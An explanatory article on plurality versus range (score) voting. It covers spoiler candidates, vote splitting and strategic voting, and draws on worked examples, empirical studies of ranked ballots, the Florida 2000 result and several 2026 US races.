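# Plurality voting and range voting: spoilers, strategic votes and the evidence

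## How do plurality voting and range voting work?

Plurality voting and range voting are two rules for electing one person to a single office. Under plurality voting, or first-past-the-post, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under range voting, or score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes plurality voting as the most widely used method. Range voting is mostly a proposal for replacing it.

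Under plurality voting, each voter names only one candidate, so two candidates with similar views can split their supporters and lose to a third whom most voters like less. Voters who expect this may abandon their favorite. Advocates of range voting say it solves both problems by letting voters score every candidate. Critics say it creates new ones, above all a temptation to exaggerate the scores.

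### Ballots and counts

In plurality voting, each voter chooses one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. With three candidates, just over a third of the votes can be enough to win.

A range ballot looks more like a customer survey. The voter scores each candidate on a scale, say 0 to 10, and may give two candidates the same score. Officials then add up each candidate's scores. Some versions count a blank as a zero, while others ignore blanks and compare averages instead of totals. The ends of the scale are a matter of convention. *Range voting* (Smith, 2000), the paper behind much of the later campaign for the rule, uses scores from −1 to +1. Dividing a score out of 10 by 5 and subtracting 1 converts it to this scale. The conversion changes every candidate's total in the same way, so their order stays the same.

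Smith treated both rules as members of one family, in which each ballot is a list of numbers, one per candidate, and the candidate with the largest total wins. A plurality ballot has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so with three candidates a voter can cast only three different ballots: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A range ballot with whole numbers from 0 to 10 can take 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 forms. More important for the argument over the two rules, a plurality voter can support one candidate only by withholding support from all the others, while a range voter can give one candidate a high score without limiting the scores the others can receive. Because both rules simply add up the ballots, a polling place needs to report only one subtotal per candidate.

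Plurality and range voting are often compared with three other rules. Approval voting is range voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Voters mark as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most marks wins. In instant-runoff voting, which some sources call ranked choice voting or the Hare rule, voters rank the candidates, and the one with the fewest first places drops out each round until one remains. In STAR voting (short for "score then automatic runoff"), voters score candidates from 0 to 5, and the two with the highest totals go to a runoff, where each ballot counts for the finalist the voter scored higher.

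### An election with three candidates

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), a simulation study of eight voting rules, gives an example with a right-of-centre candidate, a left-of-centre candidate and a left-wing candidate, here called Right, Left and Green. The version below has 100 voters. Their orders of preference come from the paper, but the scores are invented to show how a range count works.

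| Voters | Order of preference | Plurality vote | Score for Right | Score for Left | Score for Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Right, Left, Green | Right | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 24 | Left, Right, Green | Left | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 24 | Left, Green, Right | Left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | Green, Left, Right | Green | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Under plurality voting, Right wins by one vote, with 49 votes to Left's 48 and Green's 3. Left's votes come from two groups of 24 voters who agree only that Left is their favourite.

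In the range count, Right gets 49 × 10 = 490 points from its own supporters and 24 × 5 = 120 from the Left voters who have Right as their second choice, for a total of 610. Left gets 48 × 10 = 480 from its own supporters, 49 × 4 = 196 from Right's and 3 × 7 = 21 from Green's, for a total of 697. Green gets 24 × 5 = 120 from the other Left voters and 3 × 10 = 30 from its own supporters, for a total of 150. Left wins by 87 points because of the 196 points from Right's supporters, who could not have recorded that partial support on a plurality ballot.

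In head-to-head comparisons among the same voters, Left beats Right by 51 to 49 and Green by 97 to 3. A candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied such comparisons in the eighteenth century. (Some elections have none, because majority preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.) Left is the Condorcet winner here but loses under plurality voting. Plurality voting can even elect a candidate who would lose to every rival head-to-head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters in which the plurality winner gets 8 votes to the rivals' 7 and 6, but would lose to either of them by 13 to 8.

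Range voting elected the Condorcet winner in the example, but it doesn't always do so. If Right's supporters honestly thought less of Left and gave it a 2, Left's total would fall to 599 and Right would win with 610, although 51 voters would still prefer Left. Smith accepts such outcomes. He thinks a candidate should lose if 51% of voters like that candidate slightly best and 49% think the candidate is by far the worst. Anyone who believes an election should count only how many people prefer each side, not how strongly, will disagree.

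### Sincere votes, strategic votes and spoilers

Smith's view is based on utility, a number for how much a voter values the election of a given candidate. He calls an outcome best for society when it gives the highest sum of utilities over all voters. If everyone honestly wrote down their utilities, adding them would identify that outcome. But a single dishonest voter could decide the election by claiming an enormous number. A fixed scale limits how much any one voter can distort the result.

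A voter can fit utilities onto the scale by rescaling them so that the best candidate gets the maximum score, the worst gets the minimum, and the rest fall between in proportion. These scores are called normalised ratings. Suppose a voter's utilities for Right, Left and Green are 60, 30 and 10. The best and worst are 50 apart and Left is 20 above the worst, two-fifths of the way up, so the scores are 10, 4 and 0, like those of Right's supporters in the table. Normalising loses information about how strongly voters feel, since a voter who hardly cares who wins gives the same 10 and 0 as one who cares a great deal.

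A sincere vote is a ballot that reports the voter's own view of the candidates as fully as the ballot allows. Under plurality voting, that means naming one's favourite, and under range voting it usually means giving normalised ratings. A sincere approval vote is harder to define, because a voter's preferences alone don't determine which candidates to approve. Weber (1995), in *Approval Voting*, assumes that sincere voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above the average for the field. The voter with utilities of 60, 30 and 10 has an average of about 33, and so would approve only Right.

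A voter votes strategically by departing from their sincere vote to get a better result. Green-Armytage distinguishes compromising, or raising a candidate on one's ballot so that they win, from burying, or lowering a candidate so that they lose. Under plurality voting, the three supporters of Green compromise if they vote for Left, who then wins with 51 votes. Under range voting, a supporter of Right buries Left by scoring Left 0 when they think Left deserves a 4.

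Favourite betrayal means giving one's favourite less than full support to get a better result. Every compromise on a plurality ballot involves it, because the voter has only one mark to give. A bullet vote supports only one candidate although the rule allows more. It may be strategic, or the voter may honestly find no other candidate acceptable.

Most strategic voting depends on some idea of how others will vote. Voters usually get this from polls, which show the frontrunners, the two candidates thought most likely to win. In the example, the frontrunners are Right and Left, and a voter who wants to affect the result has to think about the contest between them.

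Green comes nowhere near winning but is a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes who wins. If Green had not run and all 100 people had still voted, Left would have beaten Right by 51 to 49. The cause is vote splitting, in which similar candidates divide a group's votes, so each gets fewer than the group could give a single candidate.

### Where range voting comes from

According to Weber, Jean-Charles de Borda objected in 1770 that the winner of a plurality vote among more than two candidates may not be the one the electors want, because candidates with similar positions can split a majority. He proposed having voters rank the candidates and awarding points by rank.

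Approval voting took its modern form in the 1970s. Two elections in New York State had annoyed Weber, then a graduate student at Cornell. In 1970 two candidates split the liberal vote for a seat in the US Senate, and a Conservative won it with 39%. The next year a candidate became mayor of Ithaca with 29.1%. The political scientist Steven Brams came to the idea through an interest in "negative voting", in which each person votes either for one candidate or against one. Brams and Fishburn recount in *Going from Theory to Practice* (2003) that he and Weber met at a workshop in the summer of 1976 and found that their two schemes are equivalent when there are three candidates, because a vote against one has the same effect as approval of the other two. Weber was apparently the first to use the name "approval voting". Three other analysts worked on the idea independently in the same decade.

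In a paper of December 2000, written at a research institute of the electronics company NEC in Princeton, Smith argued for using a full scale of scores in elections. He based his argument on theorems about rules that add up ballots and on a computer comparison of 31 voting systems. Judges in gymnastics and figure skating already scored performances this way, as Smith mentions, and Albert Heckscher's 1892 dissertation had proposed votes between −1 and +1. In 2005 Smith and Jan Kok founded the website RangeVoting.org, which has campaigned for range voting since.

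The site's history page, *Who invented score voting?*, also claims that Sparta and Venice each used range voting for over 500 years.

The main ancient account of the Spartan practice is in Plutarch's *Life of Lycurgus*, written centuries later. When a seat fell vacant on the council of elders, the candidates walked one by one, in an order drawn by lot, through an assembly of the people. Judges shut in a nearby room, who could hear the crowd but not see it, noted on tablets how loud the shouting was for the first man, the second and so on, and the man with the loudest shouts won. This resembles range voting in that a Spartan could shout for several candidates, and more loudly for some than for others. But nobody had a ballot, and nobody added up individual scores. Schwartzberg (2008), in *Shouts, murmurs, and votes*, treats the procedure as acclamation, a judgement by the crowd as a whole,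 and contrasts it with the counting of separate votes. She notes that Aristotle thought it childish. Girard (2010), in *Acclamation Voting in Sparta*, says only that it was "arguably" an early form of approval voting. Even the campaigners qualify the comparison, since Porter's page on the site is titled *Ancient Sparta used range voting... sort of*.

The claim about Venice is better supported, but it mislabels the voting method. From 1268 to 1797 the city's oligarchs chose their head of state, the Doge, by a ten-round procedure that Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) describe in detail in *Electing the Doge of Venice*. Some rounds cut down an electoral college by lot and others enlarged it by election, until a final college of 41 chose the Doge. Its members could approve or disapprove of as many candidates as they wished, and the winner needed 25 approvals. If nobody reached that number, they voted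 again; in 1423 Francesco Foscari had 17 approvals in the ninth ballot and 26 in the tenth. *Who invented score voting?* cites Mowbray and Gollmann and calls this range voting on a three-point scale, but the final vote they describe is approval voting with a threshold, by electors chosen partly by lot. For a long period the electors also considered the candidates one at a time, rather than filling in one ballot for all of them.

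### The two claims

Modern advocates argue from the rule itself and make two claims. The first is that range voting removes spoilers. If every voter gives Right and Left the same scores whether or not Green is running, Right has 610 points and Left 697 in either case, so Green's entry cannot change which of them is ahead. Smith makes this claim for honest voters, but adds that with strategic voters, who respond to polls, a new candidate might change the result even if everybody hates that candidate.

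The other claim is that range voting removes the need to vote strategically, but Smith says only that a range voter faces no "tactical disadvantage" in supporting a favourite. Green's three supporters can give both Green and Left a 10, so supporting Green doesn't weaken their support for Left against Right. But that would be a strategic vote, since their sincere score for Left was 7, and Smith expects calculating voters to use only the two ends of the scale.

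## How can a losing candidate change the winner of a plurality election?

In the example with Right, Left and Green, three voters out of 100 were enough to give Right the election because Left's lead was so small. A much larger majority can lose in the same way if its votes split more evenly. Suppose 60 of 100 voters are on the left and 40 are on the right. With one candidate on each side, the left wins by 60 to 40. Then a similar left-wing candidate enters and takes half of the left's votes. The right-wing candidate now wins with 40 votes to 30 for each left-wing candidate, although all 60 left-wing voters prefer either left-wing candidate to the winner.

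### When a majority is too small

The arithmetic is easy to generalise. Let b be the group's share of the vote, and suppose the group divides evenly among k similar candidates who face a single opponent. Each of the similar candidates gets b/k, and the opponent gets everything else, 1 − b. The group wins only if

b/k > 1 − b.

Multiplying both sides by k gives b > k − kb. Adding kb to both sides gives b(k + 1) > k, so the group needs

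b > k/(k + 1).

If a group splits its vote evenly between two candidates, it needs more than about 67% of the vote to beat a single opponent. With three candidates it needs more than 75%, and with four, more than 80%. A group with 70% of the vote therefore wins with two candidates but loses with three.

An even split is the worst case for the group. If its strongest candidate takes a share s of the group's votes, the condition becomes sb > 1 − b, or b > 1/(1 + s). When four-fifths of the group agree on one candidate, 56% of the vote is enough. In the example with Green, Left had 48 of the 51 votes on its side, so s was about 0.94, and the side needed 51.5% of the vote but had 51%.

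This assumes that the other side has only one candidate. If its vote is split too, a candidate needs fewer votes to win, so each side has a reason to want more candidates on the other.

A candidate who would beat either of two rivals alone can also lose when both run. For example, 40 voters might favour a right-wing candidate, 35 a left-wing one and 25 a centrist, with everyone on the left and right ranking the centrist second. The centrist would beat the right-winger by 60 to 40 and the left-winger by 65 to 35 in two-way races, but comes last when all three run because plurality voting ignores second choices.

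Something close to this happened in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The city used instant-runoff voting, and Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, used the ranked ballots to work out who would have won under other rules. Kurt Wright, a Republican, had 2,953 first-place votes, Bob Kiss, a Progressive, had 2,586, and Andy Montroll, a Democrat, had 2,063. A plurality count would have elected Wright, but he would have lost a two-way race against either of the others. Voters preferred Montroll to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, and they narrowly preferred Kiss to Wright. They also preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477, so Montroll was the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way race. The actual count eliminated Montroll and elected Kiss, so instant-runoff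 voting did not elect the Condorcet winner either.

### Telling a spoiler from a close race

A losing candidate is a spoiler if a different candidate would have won had they not run. A winner can lack a majority, and a minor candidate's votes can exceed the winning margin, without that candidate being a spoiler. Suppose A gets 45 votes, B 35 and C 20. A has no majority, and C's 20 votes are twice A's margin over B. If half of C's supporters prefer A and half prefer B, A would still win 55 to 45 without C, so C is not a spoiler. If 16 of the 20 prefer B, B would win 51 to 49 without C, so C is a spoiler, even though the plurality count is the same.

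The test therefore depends on second choices, which a plurality ballot does not record. Let m be the winner's margin over the runner-up and n the minor candidate's vote. Without the minor candidate, a share p of those voters would choose the runner-up and a share q the winner, while the rest would stay home or choose someone else. The runner-up gains pn votes and the winner gains qn. The runner-up overtakes the winner only if n(p − q) > m, or

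p − q > m/n.

For a minor candidate to change the winner, the runner-up's lead among that candidate's supporters has to be larger than the winning margin divided by the minor candidate's vote (m/n). In the example, m/n is 10/20, so B needs a lead of more than 50 percentage points. If the minor candidate has fewer votes than the margin, m/n is above 1, and no pattern of second choices could put the runner-up ahead.

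Miller (2023), in *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*, worked out every possible case with three candidates. Plurality voting has a spoiler exactly when its winner is not the Condorcet winner (the candidate who would beat each of the others head-to-head). If one losing candidate would beat the winner head-to-head, the other losing candidate is a spoiler.

A spoiler can be a strong candidate. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Mary Peltola had the most first choices, Sarah Palin came second and Nick Begich third. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022) found in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* that Begich would have beaten Peltola in a two-way race. Palin was therefore a spoiler. Alaska uses instant-runoff voting, but Miller points out that Palin would have been a spoiler under plurality voting too.

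Most people who complain about spoilers mean a weaker candidate who would lose to either of the others but takes enough votes from one of them that the other wins. Miller calls this the "Nader effect". But in the election that ended 30, 30 and 40, either left-wing candidate could have won if the other had not run, so each was a spoiler for the other.

### Florida in 2000

The Nader effect takes its name from the US presidential election of 2000. George W. Bush beat Al Gore in Florida by 537 votes and so won the presidency. Ralph Nader of the Green Party received 97,488 votes there. Bush's margin was 0.55% of Nader's total, so Nader was a spoiler if his supporters preferred Gore to Bush by more than 0.55 percentage points.

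Surveys reach too few Nader voters to be a good guide to their second choices. The 2000 national exit poll covered 13,225 voters, including 521 who had voted for Nader, and only 264 of those 521 gave a usable second choice. Herron and Lewis (2006), in *Did Ralph Nader Spoil a Gore Presidency?*, instead used electronic images of nearly all the ballots from ten Florida counties, about three million ballots, including 48,238 for Nader. Each image records one anonymous voter's choices in every contest, from president down to local offices and ballot propositions.

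Herron and Lewis used the other contests to place groups of voters on a scale from Democratic to Republican. They divided Nader's voters between Gore and Bush in the same proportions as other voters at the same point on the scale. By this estimate, about 60% of Nader's voters would have chosen Gore and 40% Bush, giving Gore a net gain of more than 10,000 votes in the ten counties. Two simpler checks, which matched Nader's voters with people who had voted like them in other contests, put Gore's share at 61% and 57.5%.

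These counties were more Democratic than the country as a whole, so Herron and Lewis treat 60% as an upper limit. The conclusion that Nader was a spoiler still holds, because his roughly 49,000 voters in the rest of Florida would have had to favour Bush by about 60 to 40 to cancel Gore's gain. A third of Nader's supporters in the exit poll said they would not have voted without him. Herron and Lewis doubt this, because Nader's voters filled in the rest of the ballot about as often as other people did. Even if a third had stayed home, Gore's gain would still have been more than ten times Bush's winning margin.

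The ballots suggest that Nader's voters were not reliably Democratic. In three statewide races with party labels, 18% of them voted for all three Democrats and 15% for all three Republicans. If all of Nader's Florida voters had split 60 to 40 for Gore over Bush, Gore would have gained a net of about 19,500 votes, which would not have changed the result in a state with a more typical margin.

The margin was only 537 votes, so many other factors were also large enough to change the result. Herron and Lewis estimate that Palm Beach County's confusing "butterfly" ballot, which led some Gore supporters to vote for Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party, lost Gore at least 2,176 votes. They also say that James Harris of the Socialist Workers Party took enough votes from Gore to change the result, since he received 562. The ballots don't support that claim. At least 550 of Harris's voters would have had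 to choose Gore, but in the ten counties only 26% of them voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, and 39% cast no valid vote in that race.

Republicans also had suspected spoilers in 2000. In *Plurality Rules Transform the 2000 Presidential Race*, FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked choice voting, reports that Buchanan and the Libertarian Harry Browne together won more votes than Gore's margin in Iowa, New Mexico, Oregon and Wisconsin. It concludes that Bush would have won comfortably without them. But their absence would have changed a state's result only if their voters favored Bush over Gore by more votes than the margin. Herron and Lewis estimate that Buchanan's voters outside Palm Beach County preferred Bush by only about 58 to 42.

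### The 2026 elections in the United States

FairVote also keeps count of winners without a majority. *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms* (Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson, 2026) lists 20 in November's congressional and governors' races: two senators, 17 members of the House and the governor of Tennessee. The article uses the count to argue for ranked choice voting. The count is straightforward, but it doesn't show how many of these races had a spoiler.

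Buskey and colleagues pick out six races in which the third-placed candidate had more votes than the winner's margin. As a test for a spoiler, the last column of the table uses their figures from 24 November to show the lead the runner-up would have needed among the third candidate's voters to win, if all other votes had stayed the same.

| Race | Winner | Runner-up | Margin | Third candidate's votes | Lead needed, in points |
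|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, House district 5 | Chuck Hubbard (Democrat) | Virginia Foxx (Republican) | 330 | Robert Luffman (Libertarian), 7,578 | 4 |
| North Carolina, House district 3 | Raymond Smith (Democrat) | Greg Murphy (Republican) | 258 | Daniel Cavender (Libertarian), 3,004 | 9 |
| Tennessee, governor | Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Jerri Green (Democrat) | 52,683 | David Hatley (independent), 195,288 | 27 |
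| Colorado, House district 4 | Eileen Laubacher (Democrat) | Lauren Boebert (Republican) | 3,525 | Douglas Mangeris (Libertarian), 12,742 | 28 |
| Mississippi, Senate | Scott Colom (Democrat) | Cindy Hyde-Smith (Republican) | 8,031 | Ty Pinkins (independent), 20,469 | 39 |
| Montana, Senate | Kurt Alme (Republican) | Seth Bodnar (independent) | 50,998 | Alani Bankhead (Democrat), 59,950 | 85 |

The six cases differ widely. In North Carolina, the Republicans would have won both seats if all the Libertarian voters had still voted with no Libertarian running and had preferred the Republicans by just 55 to 45. In Mississippi, Hyde-Smith would have needed about 70% of Pinkins's voters to win. After the polls closed, Pinkins said he was glad to have drawn support in conservative counties where Hyde-Smith otherwise did well. That suggests he took votes from her, but county totals cannot show how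 his supporters would have voted without him.

Montana's US Senate race got the most attention, partly because the suspected spoiler was a major party's candidate. Alme won the four-way race (KPAX, *Republican Kurt Alme wins Montana US Senate race*, 2026) with 48.2% of the vote, to Bodnar's 37.7% and Bankhead's 12.3%. Vanderklipp's *Three Ways to Treat Montana's Vote Splitting Problem* (2026) opens with the words "Spoiled again." It was published by the Sightline Institute, a think tank that also campaigns for electoral reform.

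The figures do not support such a firm verdict. If all of Bankhead's supporters had voted for either Bodnar or Alme, Bodnar would have needed more than 92% of them. If over 15% had stayed home, he could not have caught up. Buskey and colleagues write more cautiously that Bankhead may have been a spoiler. If she had withdrawn in the summer, the race might also have changed in other ways, for example by bringing Bodnar more money or more support from Democrats. The test cannot rule this out because it reassigns only the votes Bankhead actually received.

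In Alaska, the suspected spoiler got fewer votes than the winning margin. Senator Dan S. Sullivan, a Republican, was running for re-election against Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan was also on the ballot. The *New York Times* reported that Democrats had recruited the teacher to take votes from the senator. He got 4,829 votes, or 1.7%, according to another FairVote article, *Did the "second Dan Sullivan" affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Peltola beat the senator by 12,519 votes. She would still have been ahead if the senator had received all of the teacher's votes and all 6,229 votes for another minor candidate.

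Alaska uses instant-runoff voting, so its ballots also record second choices. Among the teacher's supporters, 34% ranked Peltola above the senator, 23% ranked the senator above Peltola, and 43% ranked neither. If anything, the teacher took more votes from Peltola than from the senator. Hutchinson found that most of the teacher's supporters who preferred Peltola also ranked the Democrat first for governor, and suggests that many were casting a protest vote. Peltola had 50.1% of first choices, so second choices were never counted. Under plurality voting, some of those protest voters might have voted for Peltola or the senator instead, since they could not have marked a second choice.

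### How common are spoilers?

Researchers estimate how often plurality voting produces a spoiler by using ballots from elections in which people ranked the candidates, because famous cases cannot show the frequency. They first count only the first choices, as a plurality count would. They then delete each losing candidate in turn, move up those ranked below, and check whether the winner changes.

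Calia and colleagues looked for spoilers in 444 elections to political office and in large organisations. They found spoilers in 29 of them under plurality voting (6.5%) and in five under instant-runoff voting (1.1%). David McCune and Jennifer Wilson compared the two rules in 170 American elections with ranked ballots. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) reports that McCune and Wilson found two elections with a spoiler under instant-runoff voting and considerably more spoilers under plurality voting.

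A larger project at the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy (IMD) covered about 4,000 elections with ranked ballots. About 2,000 of them were political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland (IMD, *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*). Ismar Volić, one of the researchers, writes in *New study finds a more effective way to hold US elections* (Volić, 2025) that spoilers occurred "up to 15 times more often" under plurality voting than under instant-runoff voting. His article also draws on 60 million simulated elections. The 15-fold difference is the largest the team found, so it is a poor guide to the typical election.

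Miller found a higher rate in England, where most contests in the general elections from 1992 to 2010 were between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. Plurality voting had a spoiler in 11.3% of 2,642 constituency contests, and instant-runoff voting would have had one in 4.6%. Voters had marked only one candidate, so Miller estimated their second choices from national surveys. He applied the same national pattern to every constituency, so the figure for any one seat is rough.

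These averages include many elections that were never close. In the English data, plurality spoilers appeared only when the third-placed candidate had at least about 7% of the vote. They appeared in roughly 5% to 15% of contests with third-place shares between about 10% and 25%, and in well over half of contests with larger shares. A rate from one set of elections therefore will not carry over to another with stronger third candidates. The rate was similar when a multi-seat form of plurality voting was applied to Scottish ballots. Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, studied 999 Scottish council elections. When they gave the seats to the candidates with the most first choices, removing a loser changed the set of winners in 105 of them.

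Plurality voting has spoilers more often than instant-runoff voting in all these data. With three candidates it can't do better, because Miller proved that every three-candidate election with a spoiler under instant-runoff voting also has one under plurality voting. The data show how large the difference is. They don't show how often range voting has spoilers, because the ballots contain no scores.

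The ballots also have limits as evidence about plurality voting. In 430 single-seat elections that Calia and colleagues examined, an average of 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate. If a researcher deletes that candidate, the ballot drops out, although the voter might have supported someone else in a real election, so the counts could miss some spoilers. The counts also err in the other direction, because people who can rank candidates have less reason to abandon a hopeless favourite, and more candidates may choose to run. Under plurality voting, some of these voters would have moved to a frontrunner and some of the candidates would have stayed out. The counts are best read as estimates of how often spoilers would occur under plurality voting if voters and candidates didn't adjust to it.

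### How parties try to prevent a split

Green-Armytage explains parties and primaries partly as a response to vote splitting. He says people with similar views agree to run one candidate, hold a vote to choose that candidate, and ask the others to stay out. In his simulations, losing candidates had a reason to withdraw more often under plurality voting than under any other rule he tested.

A primary can keep a party's vote from splitting in November, but the vote can split in the primary itself, since most American states also use plurality voting for primaries. In 2026, 125 candidates for Congress and statewide offices won their party's nomination without a majority, 93 of them for House seats. *Fewest votes wins* (Huang and Otis, 2026) reports that this is the most since FairVote began counting in 2018 and links the rise to retirements and newly drawn districts. Jim Schwartzel, a Republican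 in Florida, and Daniel Biss, a Democrat in Illinois, each won with 29% of the vote. Both ran in safe seats, where winning the primary nearly guarantees winning the general election.

A candidate who won with 29% might still have beaten every rival one-on-one, so this figure, too, counts nominees who lacked a majority, not spoilers. FairVote has some evidence that nominees without a majority are weaker. *Plurality winners in primaries hurt parties, new paper finds* reports that in elections from 2010 to 2022, they were 11.3 percentage points less likely than majority nominees to win a competitive general election. Vote splitting may have produced the wrong nominees, but crowded primaries may also be more common where a party is already divided or has no strong candidate.

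Primaries cannot help when one of the rivals runs outside the party, as Bodnar did in Montana. Early in 2026 Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, backed Bodnar over any Democrat, and Democratic supporters argued over whether to do the same. Bankhead won the Democratic nomination and stayed in the race despite heavy pressure to withdraw. On the Republican side, the sitting senator, Steve Daines, gave up his place in the primary to Alme at the last minute, which Vanderklipp describes as a way to deter a strong Democrat from entering.

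Parties also try to split the other side's vote. Political groups allied with the Democrats and Republicans spent more than $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and minor-party candidates in over 40 congressional races, according to Axios figures that Buskey and colleagues cite. One group spent nearly $4 million on a Libertarian Senate candidate in Ohio, who got 3% of the vote.

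## Why does plurality voting lead people to abandon their favourite, and how many do?

Parties try to prevent vote splitting by keeping candidates off the ballot, and voters can prevent it by abandoning a favourite who cannot win. In the example with Right, Left and Green, Left would have won if two of Green's three supporters had voted for Left instead.

### What one vote is worth

A single vote can change the result only if it breaks a tie for first place or creates one. A voter who cares only about the result should therefore consider which ties are likely and how much each would matter.

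Kawai and Watanabe (2010), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, work out the gain. Write u(i) for the voter's utility if candidate i wins, and suppose that a coin toss settles ties. If i and j are level, the voter can expect the average of u(i) and u(j) by staying home. A vote for i makes i the winner, which is an improvement of half of u(i) − u(j). If i is one vote behind, a vote for i turns a certain win for j into a coin toss, and the improvement is again half of u(i) − u(j). The two situations can therefore share one probability, p(i, j), the chance that a vote for i would make or break a tie with j for first place. Adding up over all of i's rivals, and dropping the half because it applies to every candidate alike, gives

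value of a vote for i = sum over rivals j of p(i, j) × (u(i) − u(j)).

The voter should choose the candidate with the highest value. (The formula leaves out three-way ties, which are much rarer. A similar calculation applies to the scores on a range ballot.)

Suppose one of Green's supporters has utilities of 10 for Green, 7 for Left and 0 for Right. This voter puts the chance of a tie between Left and Right at 0.001 and the chance of each tie involving Green at 0.000001.

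| Vote for | Left–Right tie | Left–Green tie | Right–Green tie | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 0.000001 × (10 − 7) | 0.000001 × (10 − 0) | 0.000013 |
| Left | 0.001 × (7 − 0) | 0.000001 × (7 − 10) | 0 | 0.006997 |
| Right | 0.001 × (0 − 7) | 0 | 0.000001 × (0 − 10) | −0.007010 |

A vote for Left is worth about 540 times as much as a vote for Green, even though the voter prefers Green. A vote for Right, the voter's last choice, has a negative value because it can only make the result worse.

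Let p be the chance of a tie between Left and Right, and let q be the chance of a tie between Green and Left, and also of one between Green and Right. To this voter, a vote for Green is worth 3q + 10q = 13q, and a vote for Left is worth 7p − 3q. Green is the better choice only if 16q is more than 7p, so q must be more than about 44% of p. In the example, q is 0.1% of p.

A stronger preference for the favourite over Left lowers that threshold, but it makes little difference at odds like these. A voter who rated Left at only 0.1, barely above Right, would still do better by voting for Left.

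### How long are the odds?

Smith argues that the odds against a trailing candidate are far longer than a thousand to one. He starts with two candidates and treats each voter as the toss of a coin that lands on the first candidate with probability p. If there are 2n other voters, the chance that they split evenly is

(2n choose n) × pⁿ × (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of about a million voters chose between two candidates by flipping a fair coin, one vote would have roughly a 1 in 1,671 chance of affecting the result. If the coin favoured one candidate by 51 to 49, the chance would fall to about 10⁻⁹⁰.

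The chance of a tie collapses because a ratio slightly below 1 is multiplied by itself many times. For a fair coin, p × (1 − p) is 0.25, and for the other coin it is 0.2499. The ratio of the two is 0.9996, and the formula multiplies by it once for every two voters. With 10,000 voters, a tie is about 14% as likely as with a fair coin. With 100,000 voters it is two billionths as likely, and with a million it is about 10⁻⁸⁷ times as likely.

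The same thing happens when a third candidate is further behind. With each extra voter, that candidate's chance of tying for first place shrinks by a larger factor than the frontrunners' chance of tying with each other, so the ratio between the two chances grows exponentially with the electorate. In an extreme example from Smith, a voter thinks a minor candidate is a million times better than one frontrunner, who is only 1.001 times better than the other. Smith reckons the voter should still choose between the frontrunners.

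This assumes that everyone votes independently with a known probability p, which isn't true of real elections. Smith also calculates that if p is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance that a vote matters is 1/V for an odd number of voters V. With a million voters, that is about one in a million rather than 10⁻⁹⁰. Actual uncertainty lies somewhere between the two cases. Polls can miss by several points in the same direction, and one piece of news can move many voters at once. A candidate polling at 3% still has very little hope, but how little depends on the chance that the polls are badly wrong. If that chance made a tie with the minor candidate only a thousand times less likely than a tie between the frontrunners, the voter in Smith's example should back the minor candidate after all.

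It is also hard to explain why anybody votes. If a trip to the polls costs a dollar and a vote has a 1 in 1,671 chance of mattering, going is justified only if the result is worth more than $1,671 to the voter. If the chance were 10⁻⁹⁰, no stake would be large enough. Smith concedes that the number of people who vote anyway could be a reason not to take theories of rational voting too seriously.

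Palfrey (1989), in *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, deals with this by limiting the theory to people who get something from voting itself, such as the feeling of having done their duty, which is enough to explain why they turn out. Their choice between candidates then depends only on how the chances of the different ties compare, so it doesn't matter if all of them are tiny. But people who vote for the satisfaction of it may also find satisfaction in voting for their favourite. In the table, the gain from switching to Left is about 0.007 on a scale where the best and worst candidates are 10 apart, so even a mild preference for voting honestly would outweigh it.

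### Expectations that confirm themselves

The chances of a tie depend on how other people vote, and they are making the same calculation. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which people vote based on their preferences and their beliefs about which candidates are in contention, and the result confirms those beliefs. They prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists.

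Under plurality voting there are usually several. Suppose the 100 voters in the example all expect the contest to be between two particular candidates and vote for whichever of the two they prefer. (Half of Left's 48 supporters have Right as their second choice, and half have Green.)

| Expected contest | Right | Left | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right against Left | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Right against Green | 73 | 0 | 27 |
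| Left against Green | 0 | 97 | 3 |

In each row the voters turn out to be right, because a candidate who gets no votes cannot tie for first place, so nobody has a reason to change their vote. Palfrey shows that with three candidates and at least four voters there are always at least three such equilibria, one for each pair of candidates.

The middle row is the worrying one because Left, the Condorcet winner, gets no votes. The 51 people who prefer Left to Right would gain if they all switched to Left, but one person switching alone would not change the result.

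In practice, few people would expect a party with 49% support to disappear, so the top row is by far the most likely. But the ballots and preferences are the same in all three rows, so the outcome depends on information from outside the ballot, such as polls, endorsements and the last result. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, describes how an early poll could decide it. Some supporters of the third-placed candidate leave, the next poll shows the candidate further behind, and more supporters leave. He calls the idea that a vote for a third candidate is wasted a self-fulfilling prophecy, but admits that his account of the process is informal.

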